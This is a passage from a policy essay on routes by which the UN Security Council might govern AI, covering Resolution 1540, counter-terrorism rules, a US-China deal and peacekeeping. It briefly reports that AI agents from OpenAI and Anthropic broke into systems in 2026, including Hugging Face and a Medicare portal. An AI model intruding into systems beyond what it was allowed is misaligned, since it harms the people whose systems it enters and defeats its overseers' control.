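An unequal rule still has some value. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many governments feared in the 1960s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is one reason. A similar rule on AI could help prevent misuse, for instance by requiring every state to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because it would exempt the developers with the most capable agents. The intrusions of 2026 involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic,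 so a rule aimed at newcomers would not have prevented them.

Other states would also want something in return. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear power. The AI equivalent might be affordable access to chips and models, which would please many developing countries and fit Fu's language about a shared asset. The United States might see this as a demand to give away its lead.

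Outside the Council, the nuclear powers did accept limits on themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles in 1972 and in 1987 agreed to destroy a whole class of shorter-range ones, with each country inspecting the other's bases. Neither trusted the other, but both could count missiles, and most silos were visible to satellites. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running chatbots, so a treaty on AI would depend on inspections or special hardware much sooner than the first missile agreements did. Even well-tested limits can lapse when relations deteriorate, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons did in February 2026.

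### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

The nuclear record suggests a practical way to avoid a veto. If the United States and China first agreed on limits between themselves, neither would have a reason to veto them, and the Council could extend them to other countries. The Council has acted quickly on similar agreements. On 14 September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and thirteen days later the Council unanimously adopted a resolution endorsing the disarmament and making it binding. In July 2015 it endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran within a week.

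In both cases, the great powers were disposing of other countries' weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrict the United States and China themselves. The Council's endorsement also did not preserve either arrangement. Russia later vetoed the renewal of an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, and the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018.

The two governments have at least started talking about AI. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Kratsios's warning to the Council that month was therefore an objection to global governance rather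 than to all international arrangements, since his government was willing to exchange information with its main rival.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

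The Council therefore has nothing specific to endorse yet. The three descriptions of the Shenzhen talks are compatible but not the same, and a commitment about military decisions would not cover a civilian AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems. Delegations would need a text that set out which systems it covered, what each side had to do and how each could check the other's compliance.

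If the two governments did write one, it would still need nine votes and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom. The French and British speeches in September suggest that both would welcome it. Russia would probably object to being told about an agreement after others had negotiated it, and so might elected members. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom brought the Council a resolution promising help to non-nuclear states threatened with nuclear attack. It passed with ten votes, one more than it needed, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

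Countries that had no part in the negotiations could reasonably ask what they would gain. An agreement between two AI powers might protect everyone from a reckless race, or it might mainly protect the two powers' companies from competitors. Even if all five permanent members were in favour, the text would still need votes from four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members acting together could block it. They could use their votes to improve the agreement, and might ask for a right to be warned about incidents, a seat in technical discussions or help with testing models.

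An agreement between the United States and China seems the most promising way past the veto, if only because every other route runs into the veto again. The Center on International Cooperation sees a bilateral deal, coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes as parallel efforts that might eventually converge. The incident channel would be the easiest place to combine them, since it already exists and restricts nobody's research. The Council could ask both countries to pass on warnings to any third country whose systems an agent had entered. Australia might then have heard about the Medicare breach in August, soon after OpenAI's security team documented it, if OpenAI had told the US government.

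## Resolution 1540 and the weapons-of-mass-destruction route

The permanent members have never let the Security Council restrict their own nuclear arsenals, but in 2004 they agreed to Resolution 1540, which binds them along with every other country. It requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and other private groups. Its text may already cover a group that uses AI to build such a weapon, and delegations could use it as a model for a new resolution on dangerous AI.

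### From the Khan network to a unanimous vote

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also ran an international smuggling business. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. That April, RFE/RL reported that Pakistan had admitted his part in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya.

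The main treaties on these weapons bind states, so a private trader who helped Khan might have broken no law in the country where he worked. President George W. Bush asked for a Council resolution on proliferation in September 2003. According to Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the resolution began mainly as a counter-proliferation initiative and became a narrower code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. China secured the removal of a reference to interdiction (stopping suspicious shipments) from the draft, its ambassador told the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 28 April 2004.

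The UN Security Council affirmed in the first line of *Resolution 1540* (2004) that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The Council said it was acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and it named no country or incident.

Members were acting largely on a future risk. No private group had built a nuclear weapon, and Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said the threat was not imminent. But Khan's sales were documented, and in 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Delegations could therefore cite actual attempts, while nobody can yet cite one for a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

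### What every state must do

Resolution 1540 has three binding paragraphs on national controls. The first bars states from supporting private actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The second requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid private actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does. The third requires states to account for related materials and equipment, guard them and control their export, even when they belong to a legitimate business such as a pharmaceutical company.

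The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. Its second paragraph therefore does not normally cover a government laboratory, although the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids the government itself to make biological weapons.

A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors how states carry out these duties. It was meant to last two years, but the Council has kept renewing it, and its current mandate runs to November 2032. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), 185 states have submitted a first report and 157 have named a contact point. Eight states have not submitted a first report. The committee must complete a comprehensive review by December 2027.

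Submitting a first report does not mean that a country has the necessary laws. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) reports that the committee worked with 64,076 possible measures for its 2016 review, or 332 for each of the 193 UN members. Only six of the eleven countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Liberia last sent the committee a national report in 2013.

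The committee cannot impose sanctions on a state that fails to comply with the resolution, and its experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. Any committee member can block the experts' proposals. The United States wants to give the experts more freedom, while Russia wants them to act under the committee's strict direction. In March 2026, three of the nine expert posts were vacant and the committee had no chair.

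### Fifteen states making law for the rest

Most Council decisions deal with a particular conflict. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, dates the shift to general rules to 2001, when the Council required all states to fight terrorism. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, treats general and abstract obligations like these as the mark of legislation. He accepts that the Council can legislate, but within limits, because its authority extends only to peace and security.

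Other critics denied that the Council had the power to legislate at all. India and Pakistan both told the Council that it had no right to compel countries to pass domestic laws (Varadarajan, 2004, *India, Pak join forces against US move on N-proliferation*). Iran's delegate said that the Charter gave the Council no authority to act as a "global legislature" (Danesh-Yazdi, *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*). Some lawyers add that, under Article 26 of the Charter, the Council submits plans for regulating armaments to the UN's members, who then decide whether to adopt them.

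Akram complained that the Council was unrepresentative and could not enforce the disarmament duties of five members that had both nuclear weapons and vetoes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). Pakistan still voted for the resolution.

Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, agreed that the Charter did not let the Council legislate for the world, but thought it could act exceptionally because the threat was urgent and no treaty covered it. He wanted governments to negotiate a treaty at the same time. They adopted one on nuclear terrorism in 2005, but 22 years after the Council passed resolution 1540 as an exceptional measure, there is still no treaty that covers everything in it.

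Defenders of the resolution can point out that Pakistan and India, which opposed it, later helped put it into practice. Pakistan passed an export-control law within months. India now runs an annual course on the resolution with the UN, and the February 2026 course trained more than 20 officials from nine countries. In March 2026, all Council members called the resolution a central pillar of non-proliferation.

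This is good evidence that governments have accepted resolution 1540, but weaker evidence that they would accept another like it, because they were legally bound to comply whether or not they agreed with how the Council had acted. Wang finds that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions in the past decade, and thinks the reaction to 1540 made it cautious.

A vote in April 2024 shows how much harder such agreement has become. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution affirming that states must not put nuclear weapons in orbit, which a 1967 treaty already forbids. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The Council could not even reaffirm an existing rule once two permanent members suspected each other of breaking or exploiting it.

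### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon has become stronger since 2023. Punzi (2024) recounts in *New technologies and AI* that OpenAI rated the danger as low in its first framework for judging such risks, published in late 2023, because its models offered about as much help as a search engine. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on its best model because it could not rule out a similar danger. When OpenAI released a new agent two months later, it treated the agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

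These were the companies' own judgements, and they concern what a model can explain more than what a person can do with that explanation. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in early 2026, novices with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable.

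The UN's scientific panel considers the size of the risk poorly understood. That would be a weak basis for emergency measures, but it justifies the small effort of checking whether existing law covers the problem.

### What the existing text already covers

Resolution 1540 covers a private group that uses AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. Its second paragraph forbids developing one by any method, whether the group learned how from a textbook, a corrupt scientist or a chatbot. The Council would not need to make a new finding, because it has already called the spread of these weapons a threat.

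States must forbid people to assist in making such weapons, but that ban would seldom cover the company whose model helped the group because its safeguards failed. Criminal law usually treats someone as an accomplice only if they knew what they were helping with. Any duty on the company to prevent misuse would have to come from the resolution's third paragraph, which covers materials and equipment.

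Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" to include technology that *could* be used to design or produce weapons of mass destruction, if it appears in a relevant treaty or arrangement or on a national control list. This does not really support Punzi's argument that the resolution seems to leave out dual-use technologies, those with both peaceful and harmful uses. Punzi calls this an important gap, but the gap is in the lists, and any government can add an AI model to its own list without asking the Council. The United States did something similar in January 2025, when it put the unpublished weights of the largest models on its export-control list, but it withdrew the rule four months later.

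Punzi also suggests that AI could count as a "means of delivery", or even as a weapon of mass destruction itself because of the disinformation it can produce. The first idea works for an autonomous drone built to spread a chemical agent, since the resolution covers unmanned systems specially designed for that purpose. The second does not work, because the only weapons the resolution covers are nuclear, chemical and biological, however much damage disinformation does.

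### Guidance from the committee

The 1540 committee could explain this to governments without a new resolution. The Council told it in 2016 and again in 2022 to take account of rapid advances in science and technology. The committee has since adopted its first voluntary technical guide, on export controls, and could write a similar one on AI.

Such a guide could advise governments to:

- check that their criminal laws cover AI-assisted development of a weapon, including attempts that fail
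- decide which specialized biological models or datasets belong on a control list
- require companies that make DNA to order to screen both the orders and the customers
- give AI developers an official to call when a user appears to be planning an attack

DNA screening would probably help most, because it works even if a group has an AI model that no regulator can reach. The committee's experts could also question AI developers directly. In March 2026 they met the delivery company DHL to learn how it screens shipments and customers, and AI companies face a similar problem in screening their users.

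The UAE Mission to the UN warned the Council, apparently in 2023, that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction. In October 2024, representatives of five disarmament bodies discussed how new technology was changing their work. C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) gives the example of chatbots that might help terrorists find instructions. Algeria told the Council in August 2025 that AI had intensified the threat from non-state actors, according to the United Nations.

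The committee does not appear to have issued any guidance on AI, but UN staff have shown interest in studying and using it. In September 2025, British universities and officials launched a project with UNODA on how new technology affects the resolution, according to UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*. That November, UNODA sought partners for an AI tool to help customs officials recognize controlled goods.

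Politics may explain part of this silence. Members rejected six versions of the committee's work programme in 2025. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat, told UNODA that the 2026 version needed only one draft, partly because it deliberately avoided subjects that might cause disagreement. AI could easily be one of those subjects. In 2004 China's ambassador insisted on every country's right to share dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries would worry that guidance on AI might become an excuse to deny them useful models.

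### Two proposals against AI-assisted biological weapons

President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025). The convention has no inspectorate, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created one. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but finds little substance in the proposal.

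Trump wanted to use AI to detect weapons programmes. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Council that governments ban people from using AI to create them, as a first narrow agreement. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei considered both misuse and loss of control too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries.

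A simple ban of the kind Amodei proposed would be easy to support because it would change very little. The convention already forbids its member states to develop biological weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 requires every state to forbid private groups to do so. Repeating the rule specifically for AI might still have some political value, as a first text that the United States and China could both accept. To make anyone safer, the agreement would have to require specific measures from developers, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge before release and protecting the weights from theft, and governments would have to negotiate the details.

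### A second resolution on the same model

A more ambitious delegation could use resolution 1540, which the United States co-sponsored, as a model and propose that the Council declare dangerous AI a threat to the peace and require every state to control it by national law. This would suit the United States better than the global governance it has rejected, because each government would write and enforce its own laws.

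When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, it could leave most definitions to others because treaties and groups of exporting countries had already listed the dangerous chemicals, microbes and equipment. AI has no comparable list, so anyone drafting a similar resolution would first have to decide what states should control.

| What states would control | How a law could define it | Main weakness |
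|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | By the amount of computing used | Smaller specialized models can also be dangerous |
| Dangerous abilities | By results on agreed tests | Governments have not agreed on the tests |
| Model weights | As files on a control list | Nobody can recall weights already published |
| Harmful uses | By what the user intends | Mostly illegal already, and developers need do nothing |

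Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. In 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A single threshold would have missed small biological models or caught many harmless general ones. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers get better results from the same computing power.

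Defining controlled software by its technique instead can also cause problems. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2020 American rule on software that analyses satellite and aerial images. Part of its definition described a type of neural network that companies everywhere used to classify pictures, so businesses such as ride-hailing services objected. Kim adds that users can retrain a civilian model for military work, so the purpose stated on an export licence is a poor guide to how the model will be used.

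Officials would then have to rely mainly on judging the user, and Kim fears this would turn a resolution about private groups into one about states. Governments can agree that a well-known terrorist organization should not have a dangerous model, but they would not agree about a university in a rival country, whose government would take a refusal as an insult or a trade barrier.

It is also unclear whether a licensed AI company would count as a non-state actor. If "lawful authority" in the definition means official permission, a company would not be a non-state actor when doing what its government licence allowed. Licensing AI developers, as Yoshua Bengio proposed to the Council, would then exclude the most important companies from the definition. If the phrase means acting on the state's behalf, an ordinary company would remain a non-state actor with or without a licence, but one building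 a model for a defence ministry might not. The second reading seems better, since a permit to run a business does not make its owner an agent of the government, but a resolution should not depend on that reading.

The drafters could avoid the problem by copying the third paragraph of resolution 1540 rather than the second. Under the third, a chemical plant has to secure its dangerous materials whoever owns it. States could similarly require anyone holding a highly capable model to protect its weights, test it and report serious incidents. Governments would probably still exempt their own military models, including some of the most dangerous systems.

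An AI agent acting on its own fits the definition even less well than a company, because it is not an individual and probably not an "entity" in the legal sense. The prohibitions in resolution 1540 also assume that someone wants a weapon. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is meant to be strong enough to stop a company from creating superintelligence by accident. It would have its parties prevent such development even in countries that had not joined. The treaty would address loss of control much more directly than resolution 1540 does, but it would also require the United States and China to stop work that both consider vital.

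When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, nearly everyone agreed that terrorists should not have weapons of mass destruction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response, whereas governments have no shared view of the dangers of AI. It predicts that several overlapping institutions will govern AI, rather than a single regime. Governments come closest to agreement on the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, and agree little on the risk of losing control of AI.

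The 2027 review is a convenient time for delegations to start with misuse. After the 2016 review, the Council adopted a resolution that strengthened the committee's work, and it could do the same again. The new resolution could include a paragraph asking states to consider AI when they update their laws and control lists. The Council could adopt that paragraph without finding a new threat, defining a frontier model or deciding whether OpenAI is a non-state actor. A permanent member could still veto the resolution. Supporters could begin earlier by asking the committee for a guide on AI, although any of its fifteen members could block the request.

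## The counter-terrorism route and the September 2026 statement

On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of al-Qaida's attacks on the United States, the Security Council adopted a presidential statement at a meeting on terrorism. Members expressed deep concern that terrorists were increasingly using new technologies. Resolution 1540 deals only with weapons of mass destruction, but the Council's other counter-terrorism rules cover almost everything terrorists do, including recruiting teenagers and raising money. A delegation could therefore raise terrorist use of AI without first persuading anyone that AI itself threatens peace.

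### The anniversary statement

Members were most specific about drones. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), they were concerned that terrorists increasingly flew drones into critical infrastructure and public places, and used them to smuggle drugs and arms. They were also particularly concerned about terrorist use of the internet. They asked governments to cooperate against the misuse of technology, but recognized that innovation could help governments fight terrorism.

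The statement may not mention AI, and Xinhua's summary of it does not. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a sentence that lists AI beside satellites and social media, but attributes it to a press statement. A delegation citing the presidential statement would do better to argue that "new technologies" includes AI. The speeches would support this reading. Channel Africa's *Terrorists turn global innovations into weapons, UN warns* reports that France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, who presided, said terrorism was using "our own innovations against us", and that members called for responsible governance of AI.

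UN News reported tense talks beforehand over references to specific groups and over new wording on technology. Neither UN News nor Channel Africa identified the groups or the wording. The Council had adopted presidential statements on terrorism in December 2022 and January 2025, so both outlets were wrong to call this one the first in five years.

Governments have long disagreed over which groups count as terrorists, since one government's terrorists may be another's allies or freedom fighters. China kept the Pakistani militant leader Masood Azhar off the UN sanctions list for years before giving way in 2019. The delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the September meeting that governments still had no universally accepted definition of terrorism and should be able to agree on what they were fighting.

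### Resolution 1373 and the bodies that apply it

The Council adopted resolution 1373 under Chapter VII on 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks. According to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the resolution requires all states to criminalize terrorist acts, suppress the financing of terrorism, stop terrorists from crossing their borders and prosecute them. These duties have no end date and are not limited to al-Qaida. The preamble describes any act of international terrorism as a threat to international peace and security, so the Council does not need to make a new finding of a threat when terrorists adopt a new tool.

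The resolution also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to monitor how states carry out these duties. Its expert body, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), visits countries with their governments' consent and tells them where their laws or border controls fall short. Neither body can punish a government. The United States drafts the Council's texts on counter-terrorism, including the December 2025 resolution to extend CTED's mandate to January 2029, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism*.

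A separate sanctions committee lists people and groups linked to al-Qaida and the Islamic State (ISIL or Da'esh). Governments must freeze the assets of those listed, stop them from travelling and deny them arms. In resolution 2253 (2015), the Council confirmed that the freeze covers resources used for "Internet hosting or related services". That wording could also cover servers running an AI model.

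Politics also affects who is on the lists. In November 2025 the Council took Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, off its sanctions list. He had once led an al-Qaida affiliate, but many members now wanted to work with his government.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee has begun to advise governments on technology. At a meeting in India in October 2022, it adopted the Delhi Declaration and promised non-binding guiding principles on drones, new ways of financing terrorism, and misuse of the internet, including for recruitment. The Council welcomed the declaration that December, in the presidential statement covered by ThePrint's *Under India’s presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations*. The committee adopted the principles on drones in December 2023 and those on financing in January 2025, when it was still negotiating those on the internet. It could write principles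 on AI in the same way, but any of its fifteen members could delay them.

### From communications technologies to AI

These texts have dealt with technology from the beginning. In resolution 1373 the Council asked governments to share information about terrorists' "use of communications technologies". In a 2012 presidential statement, members expressed concern that terrorists increasingly used the internet to recruit, to incite, and to finance and prepare attacks (OdishaTV's *UNSC*). In the December 2022 statement they condemned the flow of drones to the Islamic State and al-Qaida (MyNorthwest's *UN warns terrorist threat has increased and is more diffuse*).

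The wording has tended to lag behind the practice by several years. A speaker at a UN event in July 2026 said that one of the earliest recorded drone plots, a failed plan to spread a chemical agent from a remotely piloted aircraft, dated back more than three decades. According to the UN transcript, terrorist groups began to adapt commercial drones systematically in the later 2010s.

Officials now mention AI in most of the Council's debates on terrorism, so it will probably enter the agreed texts too. Naming AI would add little to governments' obligations, because resolution 1373, like resolution 1540, applies whatever tool a terrorist uses. It would mainly give CTED a reason to ask governments about AI during its visits. Security Council Report thinks the Council should focus mainly on this kind of work within existing agenda items and worry less about whether technology belongs on its agenda.

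### What terrorists have done with AI

Natalia Gherman, who heads CTED, told the September meeting that terrorists were using new technologies to plan attacks, gather intelligence and raise money as well as to spread propaganda. She said AI and automated content were increasing the speed, scale and precision of recruitment, particularly of young people (Xinhua, *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse*, 2026). In February, speakers at a Council meeting had already cited the Islamic State's growing use of cryptocurrency, drones and advanced AI (UN Press, 2026). In June, the acting head of the UN counter-terrorism office said that al-Qaida and the Islamic State used AI to expand their reach, recruit and mobilize resources (UN News, 2026). The Council heard the same in August, when UN Press also reported that counter-terrorism operations had weakened the Islamic State's senior leadership.

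Gherman described trends but gave no figures in the remarks that Xinhua reported. The repetition adds little evidence, because the officials work for closely connected UN bodies and depend heavily on what governments tell them. Delegates may well believe the officials, but they cannot tell from such speeches whether AI is behind 1% of terrorist recruitment or 50%.

Better documented cases mostly concern propaganda. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that helps online platforms find terrorist material, reported that it had collected more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist channels. That was a small number compared with the millions of pieces of terrorist content that Facebook alone was removing every quarter. The figure is also three years old, and AI has since become much better and cheaper. After gunmen killed more than 140 people at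 a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of the Islamic State circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader described the attack.

A few attackers have also used chatbots to prepare. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it an act of terrorism. American prosecutors said records from an AI chat application showed he had used it to research explosives. This does not show that he would have failed without it, because similar information has been available online for decades.

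Most of the larger claims are forecasts. Secretary-General António Guterres warned in June 2026 that new technologies were "super-charging" terrorism, according to IANS's *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities* (2026), but his warning was not a count of attacks. Terrorists might one day direct swarms of autonomous drones, or use an AI agent to break into a power grid. There is some evidence for the second forecast, because OpenAI's agents have shown that break-ins are possible without a human hacker. But nobody appears to have shown publicly that AI was decisive in a terrorist attack with many deaths.

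The history of drones suggests taking such forecasts seriously without assuming they will come true at once. Terrorists took more than two decades to get from a failed plot to regular use of drones. They may adopt AI much faster, because a group does not have to buy, smuggle or repair software, and it can copy a published model as often as it likes.

The Council could easily get better evidence. The Secretary-General reports to it on the Islamic State twice a year, and his 23rd report, delivered in August 2026, covered the group's use of AI (United Nations' *Joint briefing to the Security Council on the twenty-third report* (2026)). Members could ask him to list confirmed cases of AI use in the next report, due in about February 2027, explain what AI contributed to each, and keep them separate from predictions.

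### An existing mandate for one kind of misuse

Counter-terrorism is the easiest existing route to use against deliberate misuse of AI. The Council has already made the rules, pays experts to check compliance and returns to the subject several times a year. It has no such arrangements for cyber threats. The permanent members also agree that terrorism threatens peace. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the September meeting that condemning it was "one of those few things we all do together". American diplomats who oppose global governance of AI have less reason to resist a paragraph on terrorists' use of chatbots, because their government manages the counter-terrorism agenda item.

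Agreement on the threat does not guarantee cooperation against it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, warned the same meeting not to make counter-terrorism a hostage to geopolitics, and complained that countries were finding it harder to share information and give each other legal help, according to RIA Novosti. Pakistan's ambassador said existing sanctions did not deal with terrorism in all its forms. On 20 November, Pakistan called for reform of the Council's whole counter-terrorism framework (Ali, 2026, *Pakistan urges UN Security Council to reform counterterrorism framework*).

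Agreement can also make members careless. On the day of the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, the Council took the Spanish government's word and unanimously adopted a resolution blaming the Basque group ETA. Islamist extremists had in fact planted the bombs. After an attack by an AI agent, members would feel the same pressure to condemn someone quickly, and most of them would find the evidence harder to check.

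The greater weakness is that the route depends on finding a terrorist.

| Event | Do the counter-terrorism rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| The Islamic State uses AI to write recruitment messages | Yes, because states must already suppress such recruitment |
| A lone attacker on no sanctions list plans a bombing with a chatbot | Yes, through the national laws that resolution 1373 requires |
| A developer sells AI services to a listed group, knowing who it is | Probably, through the asset freeze |
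| A developer releases a model with poor safeguards, and a terrorist uses it | The terrorist's acts, but seldom the developer's negligence |
| An army uses AI to choose targets | Normally not, because the laws of war apply instead |
| A company's agent shuts down a hospital by mistake | No, because nobody intended an act of terrorism |

Delegates sometimes accuse states of terrorism, as Nebenzia did when he condemned the exploding pagers in Lebanon, but this does not put a government on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list. The counter-terrorism rules fit loss of control over AI even less well. Calling the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal terrorists would not have helped OpenAI work out how to supervise them.

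This route also risks replacing the others. The United States and China could both support a strong text on terrorists' use of AI while accepting no obligations for their own armies or leading developers. The text might still prevent some attacks, and the Council should not reject it for lacking those obligations. But a government worried about loss of control over AI would gain very little from it, and might find other governments less willing to spend time on a second AI resolution.

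### Terrorism laws used against critics

Critics of resolution 1373 object that the Council ordered every state to punish terrorism without defining it. Governments could then write broad laws, use them against opponents and call this compliance. An Ethiopian court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison in 2012 under an anti-terrorism law. In 2020 a Saudi terrorism court convicted Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for women's right to drive.

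The Council did not ask for either conviction, and both governments had imprisoned critics before 2001. The Council's defenders can fairly say that an authoritarian government would have found another charge. But the Council gave such governments a respectable reason to widen their powers, and for some time it did little to check how they used those powers. Resolution 1373 mentions human rights only in connection with refugees. Jeremy Greenstock, the committee's first chairman, said in 2002 that monitoring compliance with human-rights law was outside its mandate.

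The Council added safeguards later, declaring in 2003 that all counter-terrorism measures must comply with international law, including human-rights law. The next year, in resolution 1566, it described the acts it meant more narrowly, as serious crimes against people committed for purposes such as terrorizing the public or coercing a government. Members have since called human rights and effective counter-terrorism "complementary and mutually reinforcing" (UN News' *Security Council stresses need for collective action to combat terrorism*), and stressed the same obligations at the September 2026 meeting. The UN human rights office has produced guidance on defining terrorism. The UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism launched a position paper on AI in October 2025 (United Nations' *Counter-Terrorism Compact in Review September-October 2025*, 2025).

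People on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list have a stronger remedy. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had been unable to defend himself properly. The following year the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson, who reviews requests from listed people and can recommend their removal. But the ombudsperson cannot help a journalist whom a national court has convicted of terrorism.

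The objection is more serious with AI because people tell chatbots things they would never publish. If the Council encouraged developers to report users who seemed to be planning terrorism, a government that treats protest as terrorism could demand the names of people who had asked how to organize a march. But a developer that never reported anyone might ignore a user who was building a bomb. Any guidance from the Counter-Terrorism Committee should therefore limit reports to credible plans for serious violence, using the description in resolution 1566, and require a court order before officials could search other conversations. Developers should also publish how many reports they make and to which governments.

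## Peacekeeping, protection of civilians and the test of consent

Unlike counter-terrorism rules, which apply in every country, a UN peacekeeping mission works in one country or disputed area, normally with the host government's agreement. The Security Council sets each mission's tasks in a mandate, which it usually renews every year. Members began mentioning online falsehoods in mandates in 2019, four years before their first formal meeting on AI, so a delegation could add AI without opening a new subject. But a mandate is of little use without the host government's consent, as the UN learned in Mali in 2023.

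### False stories about peacekeepers

MONUSCO, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is there mainly to protect civilians from armed groups, some of them funded by the mineral trade. *Disinformation against UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Trithart, 2022) describes false claims that its soldiers sold weapons to those groups, exploited the country's natural resources and helped Rwandan troops. One video, purportedly showing a crashed UN drone full of gold and guns, drew more than 1.8 million views on YouTube, according to PRNigeria's *Did a UN Drone loaded with Gold, Guns Crash In D.R Congo?* In MONUSCO's *Battling fake news for peace and security in DR Congo*, Bintou Keita, then head of the mission, accused armed groups of deliberately spreading such stories to keep peacekeepers from witnessing the groups' actions.

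Some of the stories had direct effects. A youth leader in Mambasa, in the north-east, told MONUSCO that young people had blocked the mission's movements after hearing that it supplied machetes to rebels. Miyashita and Sundelin report in *Weapons of war* that women peacekeepers received threats of rape during an online campaign in January 2025, when the M23 rebels were advancing. The threats made it harder for them to move around and do their work.

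The cause of the worst violence is harder to establish. In July 2022, civilians and peacekeepers died in protests against the mission in eastern Congo, and about 400 UN vehicles had to stay off the roads. UN Peacekeeping cites this as an example of the impact of harmful information, but claims only that the violence "coincided with" growing hostility to the mission. Trithart thinks the main cause was anger that the peacekeepers had failed to protect people. That anger grew when some of them opened fire at a border post and killed two Congolese. Real cases of smuggling and sexual abuse by peacekeepers also made false accusations easier to believe. UN officials who blame such protests on disinformation may overlook the protesters' valid complaints.

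In Mali, where the UN mission MINUSMA had operated since 2013, false stories spread that peacekeepers were plundering resources, working with jihadists and attacking civilians. Researchers traced much of this material to local groups and media with financial ties to Russia, whose Wagner mercenaries had arrived in 2021. According to Trithart, the Malian government had also become a major source of disinformation. The mission could hardly accuse the government of lying, because it needed the government's consent to operate.

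### Disinformation in the mandates

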